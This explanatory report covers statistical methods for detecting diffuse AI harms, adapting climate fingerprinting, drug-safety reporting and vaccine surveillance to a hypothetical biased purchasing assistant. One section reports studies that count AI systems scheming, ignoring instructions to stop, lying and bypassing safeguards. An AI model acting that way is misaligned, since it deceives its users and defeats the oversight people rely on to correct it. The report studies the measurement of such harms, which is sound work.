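For a steady trend, a formula published by Elizabeth Weatherhead and colleagues in 1998 gives the approximate wait:

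years = [3.3 × (σ/trend) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

The formula assumes monthly data. σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, the trend is the change per year, and φ (phi) is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. The 3.3 corresponds to the 2.80 in the sample-size formula, but for 90% power. With noise of 1 and a trend of 0.1 per year, detection takes about 10 years if φ is 0 and about 15 if φ is 0.5. An auditor with only one reading a year, the same noise of 1 and no correlation between years would need about 24 years.

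If the purchasing assistant spreads steadily until every firm uses it after five years, its 1-point bias raises A's share of balanced purchases by 0.2 points a year. This trend lasts only five years, but detecting it would take almost nine if shared shocks move A's share by about 1.6 points from month to month, even when the shocks in different months are unrelated.

The auditor could instead compare average shares before the launch and after full adoption. This would take about 39 months of data from each period for 80% power. But the two periods would be five years apart, and anything else that changed in those years could explain the difference.

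### Substitutes for a control run

Nobody can rerun the economy without the AI, and economists have no agreed model that could simulate it. Records from before the launch show how much A's share used to fluctuate, provided firms still record purchases the same way.

Even a good model might not be enough to stand in for a world without the AI. *Improving Optimal Fingerprinting Methods Requires a Viewpoint beyond Statistical Science* (2024) questions the climate method's assumptions that responses are linear, that causes don't interact, and that natural variability stays the same. AI could violate all three. For example, suppliers may change their prices in response to the assistant's choices, and monthly noise may grow if many firms react to news through the same model. An auditor therefore has to find comparisons in the real world.

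**Firms that don't use the assistant.** Adopters may have preferred A all along, so the auditor should compare changes in A's share rather than the share itself. If A's share rises from 54% to 55.5% among adopters and from 50% to 50.5% among other firms, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, works only if A's share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the assistant. That assumption fails if, for example, a firm opens a warehouse near supplier A at the same time as it adopts the assistant.

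The comparison also fails if the assistant affects firms that don't use it, which economists call a *spillover*. Buyers at other firms may notice A's growing sales, take them as a sign of quality and start choosing A in close cases. If this raises A's share at those firms by 0.4 points, the estimated effect falls from 1 point to 0.6, although A has gained more orders in total.

In a **staggered rollout**, firms receive the assistant on different dates, so those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. This is better than comparing adopters with firms that never wanted the assistant, especially if the dates depend on something unrelated to the outcomes, such as the order of customer numbers. It's less useful if the most eager firms go first.

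A less obvious mistake is to use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. Suppose an early adopter uses the assistant for half its balanced orders in the first year and for all of them in the second. Its share of orders going to A rises by half a point each year. A later adopter starts in the second year, also with half its orders, and its share also rises by half a point. Subtracting one rise from the other gives zero, which hides the bias. The auditor should compare later adopters only with firms that have not yet started, and none are left once the last firm joins.

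The assistant's provider could run a **randomised holdout** by keeping some firms, chosen at random, on the old purchasing process. Random choice removes the problem of self-selected adopters, and the holdout can be small if the rest of the sample is large. To detect a 1-point bias with 80% power, a 5% holdout needs about 20,700 decisions, alongside 392,000 made with the assistant. If decisions within a firm are correlated, the provider needs more decisions, preferably from more firms.

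The spillover problem remains even with a holdout, because the held-out firms still buy in a market where everyone else uses the assistant. The comparison therefore leaves out any effect the assistant has on the whole market. The provider could capture more of that effect by holding out entire regions, but would then have only a few regions to compare. Outside auditors usually can't create a holdout, because they don't control who gets the product.

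When the assistant launches in one region, the auditor can combine figures from several others into a comparison called a **synthetic control**. For example, a blend of 60% of one region's figures and 40% of another's may closely match the launch region's figures from before the launch. The auditor then checks whether the launch region departs from the blend afterwards.

To see how large a gap can arise by chance, the auditor repeats the exercise for each region without the assistant, as if the launch had happened there. These false launches serve the same purpose as control-run segments. With 19 comparison regions, the region where the assistant really launched would have the largest of the 20 gaps by chance 5% of the time, so the method can't support a false-alarm rate below 5%. Allen and Tett describe the same limit for control runs, where about 15 independent segments can't support a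 rate below roughly 5%. A blend that misses the region's normal share by a point also can't reliably detect a 1-point bias. The method also needs regions that the AI has not reached.

**Differences between model versions.** An auditor can still compare versions when every firm uses the assistant. If A's share jumps on the day the provider replaces one version with another and changes nothing else, the new version is the likely cause. Preferences can change sharply between versions. The Gemini model, for example, switched from preferring the bottom row of a shopping page to preferring the top. The comparison is stronger if the provider runs both versions at once and randomly assigns orders to them.

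But this comparison measures one AI against another. If both versions favour A by 1 point, perhaps because they were trained on the same data, the difference is zero and the auditor misses the effect. Using a competitor's model as the comparison may not help, since models from different developers often make the same errors.

A bias is hardest to detect when nearly everyone uses the system, because there may be no unaffected firms or regions left for comparison. The total harm is also greatest then. A provider that wants to measure the bias later should set up a holdout before the assistant becomes standard.

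### A fingerprint for the purchasing assistant

No single substitute is very reliable, but an auditor can combine them. If the assistant itself favours A, the shift should appear only among adopters, begin with one model version, grow with use and be absent from purchases made by people. Other explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Only among adopters? | Begins with a model version? | Grows with use? | Absent from purchases made by people? |
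|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant favours A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A becomes more attractive to all buyers | No | No | No | No |
| Adopters already preferred A | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Adopters change their purchasing rules when they install the update | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |

The last row shows why purchases by people at the same firms are valuable. A new rule in A's favour could take effect at exactly the same time as an update, but it would normally affect human buyers too.

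The auditor can then use the same regression as the climate scientists. Suppose swapped-name tests of the new version show a 1-point lean toward A. The predicted rise in A's share of a firm's balanced purchases is then 1 point multiplied by the fraction that the assistant handles:

| Balanced purchases handled by the assistant | Predicted effect of the assistant | Observed rise in A's share |
|---|---|---|
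| None | 0 points | 0.40 points |
| 25% | 0.25 points | 0.65 points |
| 50% | 0.50 points | 0.90 points |
| 100% | 1.00 point | 1.40 points |

A market-wide rise of 0.4 points plus the predicted effect, with β = 1, fits these invented figures perfectly. Real figures would contain noise, which the auditor would have to estimate from the period before the update. A β clearly above zero would mean the auditor has detected the pattern. A β near 1 would also show that the bias in real use is about as large as in the tests. If β were 3, either the test cases did not resemble real orders or something else was helping A at the firms that use the assistant most.

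Spillovers would still distort the estimate. If human buyers everywhere began to copy the assistant, the regression would count their shift as part of the market-wide rise and understate the assistant's effect.

Firms might also send the assistant the orders that suit A and leave the rest to people. A's share would then rise among the assistant's orders and fall among the human ones, with no change in the firm's total. An auditor who looked only at the assistant's orders would mistake this sorting for bias. Randomly assigning balanced orders to the assistant or a person would prevent this.

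Totals can also hide a real bias. If the assistant favours A for paper and B for printer ink, the two effects may cancel. *Timing of the Departure of Ocean Biogeochemical Cycles from the Preindustrial State* describes the same problem in the oceans, where increases in some regions offset decreases in others, and uses a spatial fingerprint instead of the global average. The auditor could keep product categories separate. But with enough categories, model versions and types of firm to choose from, some combination will look suspicious by chance, so the auditor should write down the expected pattern before looking at the orders.

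## What can incident reports show?

An auditor with access to purchasing records can compare firms, regions or model versions. For most harms from AI, nobody keeps such records, so the available evidence consists of complaints, news stories and social media posts from people who noticed something had gone wrong.

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them *spontaneous reports* when they suspect that a drug has caused a problem. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, point out that these reports cover only people who took a drug and then fell ill. They leave out users who stayed well, so nobody can calculate from them what share of users the drug harms.

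### Comparing shares instead of rates

Regulators work around the missing denominator with *disproportionality analysis*, which compares shares of reports. If one harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product, the product may deserve a closer look.

Suppose a public database holds 20,000 complaints about AI systems, 1,000 of them about system X. Harm H, such as dangerous advice about medicine doses, appears in 30 of the complaints about X and in 200 of the 19,000 complaints about other systems.

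| | Reports naming H | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other systems | c = 200 | d = 18,800 | 19,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the measures that drug regulators most often calculate from such a table. The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

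[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 3.00% / 1.05% = 2.85

The *reporting odds ratio* uses odds instead of shares, (a/b)/(c/d), and comes to 2.91. The two ratios are close when the harm is a small part of all reports.

The *information component* compares the number of reports that mention both X and H with the number expected if the two were unrelated. H appears in 230 of the 20,000 reports, or 1.15%, so we would expect about 11.5 of X's 1,000 reports to mention it. The observed count is 30, so the information component is the base-2 logarithm of 30/11.5, which is 1.38. A value of zero means the observed count equals the expected count, and each additional unit means the ratio of observed to expected doubles. Analysts commonly add 0.5 to both counts first, which gives 1.35.

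That small addition matters when there are few reports. If a database contains one report of some harm where 0.01 were expected, the raw ratio is 100. Adding 0.5 to both numbers brings it down to 2.9. The same addition barely changes the result for X, from 2.61 to 2.54, which is appropriate because 30 reports are much better evidence than one. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. *Empirical Bayes* methods use the database itself to set the amount of shrinkage. They estimate how widely the ratios usually vary across all pairs of product and harm, then pull each ratio toward the usual value, most strongly where reports are few. Without shrinkage, single reports would trigger a very large number of alarms in a large database. Suling and Pigeot calculate that 15,000 drugs and 15,000 possible reactions make 225 million tables like the one above.

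Whether X raises an alarm depends on which rule is used. One common rule requires a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. X easily meets this rule, with a chi-square of about 30. It also meets the usual test for the odds ratio, because the 95% confidence interval, 1.97 to 4.29, excludes 1. The usual empirical Bayes rule is stricter and requires the lower end of a 90% interval to be at least 2. If we approximate the full method with the simple addition of 0.5, the lower end is about 1.8, so X narrowly fails to raise an alarm.

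### What else changes the ratio

Most harms never reach a database. This *under-reporting* doesn't change the ratio if people report the same fraction of problems, say one in fifty, for every system and every harm, because all four cells shrink by the same factor. The ratio also stays the same if X's users become twice as likely to report every kind of harm, because a and b both double. It does change if they become more likely to report H in particular.

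Publicity can raise the proportional reporting ratio even when X is no more harmful than before. If a newspaper links X to H and the number of reports that name both doubles to 60, the ratio rises to about 5.5.

A burst of reports about another system can hide a signal for X. If a lawsuit over system Z brings in 1,000 new reports of H, H becomes so common in reports about the other systems that X no longer stands out. Drug-safety specialists call this *masking*. An analyst can undo it by leaving Z out of the comparison, but has to notice the problem first.

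Duplicate reports can also create a false signal, since a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event. If 20 of X's 30 reports of H describe one accident, X has only 11 separate cases of H, and the signal disappears.

| What happened | H reports on X | H reports on other systems | Proportional reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 30 of 1,000 | 200 of 19,000 | 2.85 |
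| Publicity doubles the H reports on X | 60 of 1,030 | 200 of 19,000 | 5.53 |
| A lawsuit brings 1,000 H reports on Z | 30 of 1,000 | 1,200 of 20,000 | 0.50 |
| Twenty of X's reports describe one event | 11 of 981 | 200 of 19,000 | 1.07 |

Even if nothing distorts the ratio, it does not measure risk. If X has 100 million users and the other systems together also have 100 million, X has 0.3 reports of H per million users and the others have 2. X's users report H about a seventh as often as other people do, yet the ratio is still 2.85, because their rate of reporting other harms is an even smaller fraction of other people's. Risk can also rise without changing the ratio. If an update made X twice as likely to cause every kind of harm, each harm's share of X's reports would stay the same, and so would all of X's ratios.

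Cutroneo and colleagues object that many published studies treat these ratios as measures of danger, a habit critics call "pharmacovigilance syndrome". They see disproportionality as a first screen, to be followed by reading the individual reports. In their view, it works best for serious events that are rare but often caused by drugs when they do occur, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms. A one-percentage-point bias in an everyday decision is nearly the opposite case, because the outcome is common and AI causes only a small share of cases.

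### When uneven reporting has a limit

The ratio would be more useful if an analyst could say how uneven the reporting might be. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a test for identifying groups of people that a system harms more than average. They assume that the database covers a single system and that the make-up of its users is known.

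If a group makes up 10% of users and 20% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 2. That factor has two possible sources:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

A group's *relative risk* is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its *relative reporting* is its number of reports per harm divided by the same number for all users. If the test shows that a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and the analyst assumes that its relative reporting is at most b, then its relative risk is at least β/b. For example, with β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, members of the group suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user.

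The test is sequential, so an administrator can check it after every new report without pushing the false-alarm rate above the chosen limit. Dai and colleagues tried it on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They added the reports in the order the authorities received them in 2021, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm across all groups.

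With β set at 2, one version of the test singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports from all groups together (23 March), and another did so after 69 (28 March). The studies that established young men as the most affected group came later. A third version needed only 34 reports, but it relies on an approximation that strictly holds only for large samples. All three versions singled out boys aged 12 to 17 in May, which makes sense because the vaccine became available to children aged 12 to 15 only that month.

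The replay makes the method look slightly better than it should, because Dai and colleagues already knew that myocarditis was the reaction to look for. They suggest, though, that an administrator could have learned this from case studies from early 2021. They also had to estimate the share of vaccinated people who were young men by multiplying the share who were men by the share in that age group. Their reason for choosing the value of 2 differs from the formula above. They assumed that no group sends in mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting, so if a group's reports exceed twice that rate, some of them must be real cases.

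Nobody can determine b from the reports, but a second experiment gives an idea of how large it might be. Dai and colleagues used records of mortgage applications to three large American lenders to simulate complaints from rejected applicants. They wanted to find groups whose financially healthy applicants were often rejected. When every rejected applicant complained, financially healthy or not, the relative reporting of one group reached 2.3. At β = 1.8, the formula would guarantee only a relative risk of at least 0.78 for that group, which is no evidence of extra harm. The test did better than its guarantee in practice, and in one version the first group it identified had an average relative risk of 1.89. But it needed about 10,000 reports on average to identify a group, compared with about 500 at β = 1.2.

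For the purchasing assistant, the formula leaves much less room for differences in reporting. Suppose suppliers A and B can both complain whenever they lose a balanced order. B loses 51% of these orders instead of 50%, so it is over-represented among the losers by a factor of 1.02. To conclude that B suffers any extra harm, the auditor must know that B's relative reporting is below 1.02. If B's sales staff were 4% more likely to complain than A's, an unbiased assistant would produce the same pattern of complaints.

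The auditor would also need about 19,600 reports, the same as the number of decisions an auditor with full records needs. If suppliers complained about one lost order in a thousand, collecting that many reports would take nearly 20 million balanced orders. Even that rate may be optimistic, because suppliers can't report a harm they don't notice, and B's staff can see only that a customer chose a competitor, which happens half the time anyway.

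### What AI incident databases count

The best-known collections of AI incidents don't meet the conditions for this test. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude them because they list accidents but aren't tied to a defined group of users. The public AI Incident Database contains news reports and other accounts that editors select. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents from the news automatically and had listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards by September 2026. The OECD says AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Much of any rise in the count may therefore come from journalists writing more about AI.

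Editors' choices also affect the numbers. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and 14 of those fall under political influence, compared with 11 of the other 133 incidents. A disproportionality analysis by country would give Kosovo a proportional reporting ratio of about 11 for that category. The cluster arose because Atherton saw some reports about the Kosovan election, became curious and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

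Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a more careful way to use these sources. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be recorded. Under the framework, analysts precisely define the harm, the people at risk and the period, then estimate harm and exposure separately. They classify a problem as "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and as "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. If the evidence is too thin, they should decline to classify it.

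Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which Americans turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching entries for 2024, describing two harms. For 2025 it found 12 entries, describing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of the increase in harms comes from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The OECD's monitor yielded 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

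They therefore turned to usage figures and estimated that conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm, measured by bad responses, rose by a factor of 1.7, but the rate per conversation fell by a little under half. Anyone who looked only at the growing number of incidents could have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

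The two estimates are less independent than they sound. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate, which they derived from what OpenAI had published about its own models. The fall in harm per conversation is therefore essentially OpenAI's own figure, applied to every chatbot in the country. After allowing for errors in each estimate, they put the chance that the trend is really "mitigating" at 59%, with a 32% chance that it can't be classified and a 10% chance that the problem is escalating.

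### Counting AI systems that misbehave

Researchers can also search for incidents directly. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend. They collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, contained certain alarming words and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A second model scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9 and gave 895 posts at least a 5. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Many involved behaviour related to scheming, such as ignoring an instruction to stop, without clear evidence of concealment.

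The number of incidents found rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, an increase by a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and the number expressing a negative reaction to AI rose by a factor of 1.3.

If the rise in incidents came only from more people joining X, or from complaints about deceitful chatbots becoming more popular, the posts and the incidents should have grown at about the same pace. Incidents grew almost three times as fast as posts, so these changes can't explain the whole rise.

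However, it can't separate worse behaviour from wider use. Companies released a string of new AI agents during those months, and an agent that can delete files gives users far more to complain about than a chatbot does. If agent use grew fast enough, incidents would have multiplied even with no change in how each agent behaved. Users may also have learned to post screenshots with their complaints, which would lift more posts over the threshold of 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues name wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models as possible causes, and say their method can't distinguish between them.

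Errors by the scoring model could also have inflated the count. It accepted only about 0.5% of the posts it read, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% would be enough to produce all 895. The researchers checked the model against two human judges on 52 posts, and it agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other. But by the rule of three, even no mistakes on 52 posts would only rule out error rates above roughly 6%. The total of 698 is therefore quite uncertain. The growth is more certain, because a constant error rate would have made false incidents grow only as fast as the posts, by 1.7 times.

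The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the British government. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. If July was only a little above 300, June had roughly half as many incidents as the month to 12 March. It seems unlikely that people used AI agents half as much in June as in March, so swings this large probably partly reflect what users choose to post. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers and that the observatory believes it undercounts the problem.

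According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. The observatory's total for 2026 was then a little over 1,600. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap suggests that little of the companies' own evidence reaches the public.

The OECD's monitor recorded news coverage of the July figure as a new incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Anyone who added the two sources together would count the 300 cases individually and then count the coverage of them as one more incident.

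### Who has to report what

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the dependence on journalists and social media. As of December 2026, few such laws exist, and they cover a narrow range of events.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so for now the obligation falls mainly on the developers of those general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues say that the reports go to different authorities and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

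California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a handful of leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, but it doesn't require anyone to make the reports public.

**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similarly narrow, and its duties begin only in 2027.

No US federal law imposes a general duty to report AI incidents. The policy publication *Transformer* counted three major proposals for regulating frontier AI in Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Older rules still apply to AI in some products. For example, medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused.

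All these duties begin with an event that somebody can recognise as serious, and the purchasing assistant never causes one. Even a provider that knew about the bias could not fill in an incident form, because it could not tell the 10,000 extra orders that A gains in every million from the 500,000 that A would have won anyway. Lowering the threshold for seriousness would not help, because there would still be no single event to report.

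Mengesha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about harms that are too diffuse or too private for anyone to report, and recommend surveys and data from providers instead. The AI Act may offer an opening for this, because it also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, though it doesn't say how to analyse it. A rule meant to catch the purchasing assistant would have to require totals, such as the number of balanced orders it handled each quarter and the share that went to each supplier.

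## What does a surveillance network with known exposure add?

Medicine already collects totals of this kind. Since 1990, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a group of large health care organisations have run the Vaccine Safety Datalink. It records how many people receive each vaccine, which illnesses doctors later diagnose in them, and how long each person is observed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a larger network, Sentinel, which it uses mainly for drugs. Unlike voluntary reports, these records include people who stayed well, so researchers can calculate how often a harm occurs.

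### One query, many sets of records

Neither agency keeps a central database of patients. According to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System*, each organisation in Sentinel converts its own billing and medical records into a common format. An operations centre writes one program, every organisation runs it on its own computers, and only results that don't identify patients go back to the centre. The FDA can't open the records. The Datalink works similarly. Outside researchers can propose a study, but the analysis runs at each site and only combined figures leave it, according to the National Academies' *Data Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025).

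The files can be very simple. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes building the Datalink's early-warning system on weekly files of only 5 to 10 variables, such as the number of people vaccinated that week and the number with each outcome, split by age and sex. Researchers kept asking for more detail, but Davis's team learned to refuse because larger files would have taken programmers' time away from the weekly routine.

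These networks usually measure exposure in *person-time*. Observing 1,000 people for three weeks gives 3,000 person-weeks, and someone who changes insurer after one week contributes one person-week. If vaccinated people have 20 seizures in 100,000 person-weeks and a comparison group has 30 in 300,000, the rates are 20 and 10 per 100,000 person-weeks, and the *rate ratio* is 2.

The same arrangement would suit firms that use the purchasing assistant. Suppose 200 firms each log 500 balanced orders. A firm working alone has only about a 7% chance of detecting the 1-point bias, because the noise in its own figure is 2.2 points. Without sharing individual orders, every firm could run the same query and report how many balanced orders it had and how many of them went to A. Pooling these counts reduces the noise to 0.16 points, assuming independent orders, so the bias is more than six times the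 noise.

Sentinel had 128.7 million people actively enrolled in April 2024, and 1.3 billion person-years of data, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). The Datalink is much smaller, with more than 12 million people a year across 13 organisations, according to Sundaram's *2026 Updates on Vaccine Safety for Viral Illnesses* (2026). The CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* lists 11 of those organisations as supplying data. But the Datalink's researchers can read the medical charts behind a suspicious number, which settled one of the cases below.

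Sentinel's future form is unsettled. Harvard Medical School reported that the previous main contract could reach $220 million over five years. In March 2026 the FDA awarded a bridge contract worth up to $31.7 million, according to HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026). Its first period ended on 28 September 2026, with an option for another year. Minutes published by the FDA (2025) describe a planned "Sentinel 3.0" in which FDA staff, not contractors, would run the analyses. Minutes of a second meeting that month (FDA, 2025) leave open whether the newer part of the network, which links insurance claims to medical records, will keep its present architecture. A sister network for vaccines and other biological products is also in transition, and a June 2026 notice on FedOps (2026) announced a stopgap contract to keep it running.

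### Whom to compare with

A network can compare the outcome rate in exposed people with past rates, with the rate in other people on the same dates, or with the same people's rate at another time. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 vaccine studies that used this kind of rapid monitoring. Fourteen used historical rates and eight used other people observed at the same time, so some used both.

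A surveillance network can compare the number of seizures among vaccinated people with the number expected from historical rates. If past records show 10 seizures per 100,000 person-weeks, and vaccinated people have contributed 300,000 person-weeks, the expected count is 30. This comparison is available from the first week because the historical data already exist. But it controls for very little, so a bad flu season, a new diagnostic code or an unusually frail group of early recipients can push the count above 30.

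Sundaram illustrates **concurrent comparators** with a person who is vaccinated on 30 May and falls ill on 3 June, within the *risk window* of the first 21 days after vaccination. The researchers compare this person with similar people who had the same vaccine around 2 May and are therefore in the *control window*, days 22 to 42, on 3 June. Everyone in the comparison chose to be vaccinated and is observed on the same date, so neither health habits nor the season explains a difference. However, comparators are scarce in the first weeks of a campaign, because hardly anyone has reached day 22. The comparison would also largely miss a harm that lasts for months, because the harm would raise the rate in both windows.

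In **self-controlled designs**, researchers study only people who had the illness and check whether it occurred in the risk window or at another time. This cancels out genes, income, chronic disease and anything else that stays the same for each person, but researchers still have to adjust for season and other things that change over time.

When the two windows are equally long and the vaccine is harmless, an illness is equally likely to fall in either. That is the purchasing auditor's problem again, with a baseline of 50%, so the same formula gives the number of illnesses needed for 80% power:

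| True rise in risk | Share of illnesses in the risk window | Illnesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 70 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 200 |
| 20% | 54.5% | 950 |
| 2% | 50.5% | 80,000 |

The purchasing assistant raises A's orders by 2%. Suppose every active member of Sentinel took a drug that raised the risk of an illness by the same percentage, and the illness normally struck one person in 10,000 in each window. There would be about 26,000 cases, a third of the number needed to detect the increase. A network with known exposure is therefore good at detecting large increases in rare harms or small shifts in common outcomes, but it can't detect small increases in rare harms.

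An auditor could adapt all three comparisons to the purchasing assistant, using earlier years, orders that people placed on the same day, or the same firm before and after adoption. The last of these, the self-controlled comparison, would be the hardest. Gandhi and colleagues note that rapid monitoring suits vaccines because exposure is brief and the harms of interest appear soon afterwards, and they found no study that used it for other medicines. A firm that adopts an assistant uses it every day, so no later period is free of its effect. Service outages might provide some unexposed time, but people's hurried orders during an outage may not be typical.

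### The Datalink's record

The Datalink's best-known success concerns a vaccine licensed in 2005 that protects against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) in one injection. Seizures, almost all of them caused by fever, peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Davis reports that children who had the combined injection were 1.98 times as likely to have a seizure as children who had the varicella vaccine separately from the other three (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). The CDC then recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children, unless a parent preferred the combination.

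Researchers already knew that the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused some seizures, so a comparison with unvaccinated children would have shown an increase but not whether combining the vaccines raised the risk further.

In three years of monitoring, the Datalink produced ten signals. One led to a change in national vaccine policy, and investigators traced the other nine to data errors, differences between the groups, changes in diagnostic coding and similar causes. A signal alone is therefore poor proof of harm, but the hit rate is tolerable for an alarm because ten signals in three years is few enough to investigate each one properly.

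A pilot before the launch had already shown that records can point to the wrong conclusion. The team tested its method on two vaccines against pertussis (whooping cough), an older one made from whole bacteria and a newer one made from purified parts. Earlier trials had led them to expect fewer seizures with the newer vaccine, but the data showed more. Recorded seizures had been rising over time, most likely because the health plans were getting better at collecting data, and the newer vaccine came later. To use invented numbers, if the true rate fell from 10 to 6 seizures per 100,000 children while the share that reached the database rose from 40% to 80%, the recorded rate would rise from 4 to 4.8. When the team controlled for the time trend, the data showed fewer seizures with the newer vaccine, as expected.

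Later signals have faded for other reasons:

- Early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix found a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. Gandhi and colleagues report that the increase did not last as surveillance continued.
- The first analysis of vaccines against the respiratory virus RSV linked one of them to a shortage of blood platelets. Investigators read the charts of 51 patients and found that 40 had a chronic or unspecified form of the disorder that began before vaccination. According to Sundaram, the association vanished when they repeated the analysis with confirmed cases only.
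- In November 2022, the Datalink raised a signal for stroke after Pfizer's bivalent COVID-19 booster, which the agencies made public in January 2023. Other monitoring systems didn't see it. Later self-controlled studies, one of them in the records of Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, found no significant increase either.

The stroke case is the most instructive for AI because chart review did not settle it. The agencies could check the finding against separate populations and with a different study design. A single developer's logs would not allow that, even if they were very large.

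Finding no increase is also weaker evidence of safety when the network is smaller. When voluntary reports linked a new meningitis vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome in 2005, the Datalink showed no increase, and vaccination continued. Davis calls this result reassuring but adds that a firm answer needed a considerably larger study.

Sentinel has been used more to answer specific questions than to screen for unexpected harms. The FDA counts 784 completed analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 drug label changes and one product withdrawal, among other decisions. Sentinel's routine screening for unexpected harms had produced two statistical alerts by the 2025 assessment, and the FDA closed both after a preliminary look. The FDA judges Sentinel insufficient for many other questions, mostly because insurance claims lack the necessary detail or suitable methods don't exist yet.

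### A log for AI decisions

An equivalent network for AI would need a record of which model version touched which decision and what happened afterwards. For the purchasing assistant, the parts correspond roughly as follows:

| In the Datalink | For the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|
| Vaccine brand and date | Model version, instructions and time of the decision |
| Coded identity of the patient | Coded identity of the firm and the order |
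| People or periods without exposure | Balanced orders that people decided without the assistant |
| Later diagnosis | Supplier chosen, price paid, late deliveries and defects |
| Illnesses chosen in advance | A's share of balanced orders, chosen before launch |
| A public agency and its health care partners | An operator independent of the developer and of both suppliers |

The results would be interpretable only if the records met three conditions. The log has to record the assistant's recommendation separately from the firm's order, since buyers sometimes overrule the assistant. The firm has to classify an order as balanced before the assistant sees it, or the assistant's scoring could hide the bias. Finally, a shared code has to link the developer's records to the firm's, because the developer usually knows the exact model version while the firm knows how the order turned out.

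Independence also matters after the analysis. Davis stresses that investigators need to publish findings even when they may be costly for manufacturers or awkward for governments. Sundaram notes that over the past year there have been few opportunities to present influenza vaccine safety data to the public through the CDC's advisory committee, so even a working network's findings can fail to reach some of the public.

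The most developed proposal comes from medicine. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time a person or another program uses a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and an identifier, the model version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal steps, outputs, later outcomes and user feedback. Hospitals can add outcomes weeks later and note how strongly the AI's output is linked to the outcome.

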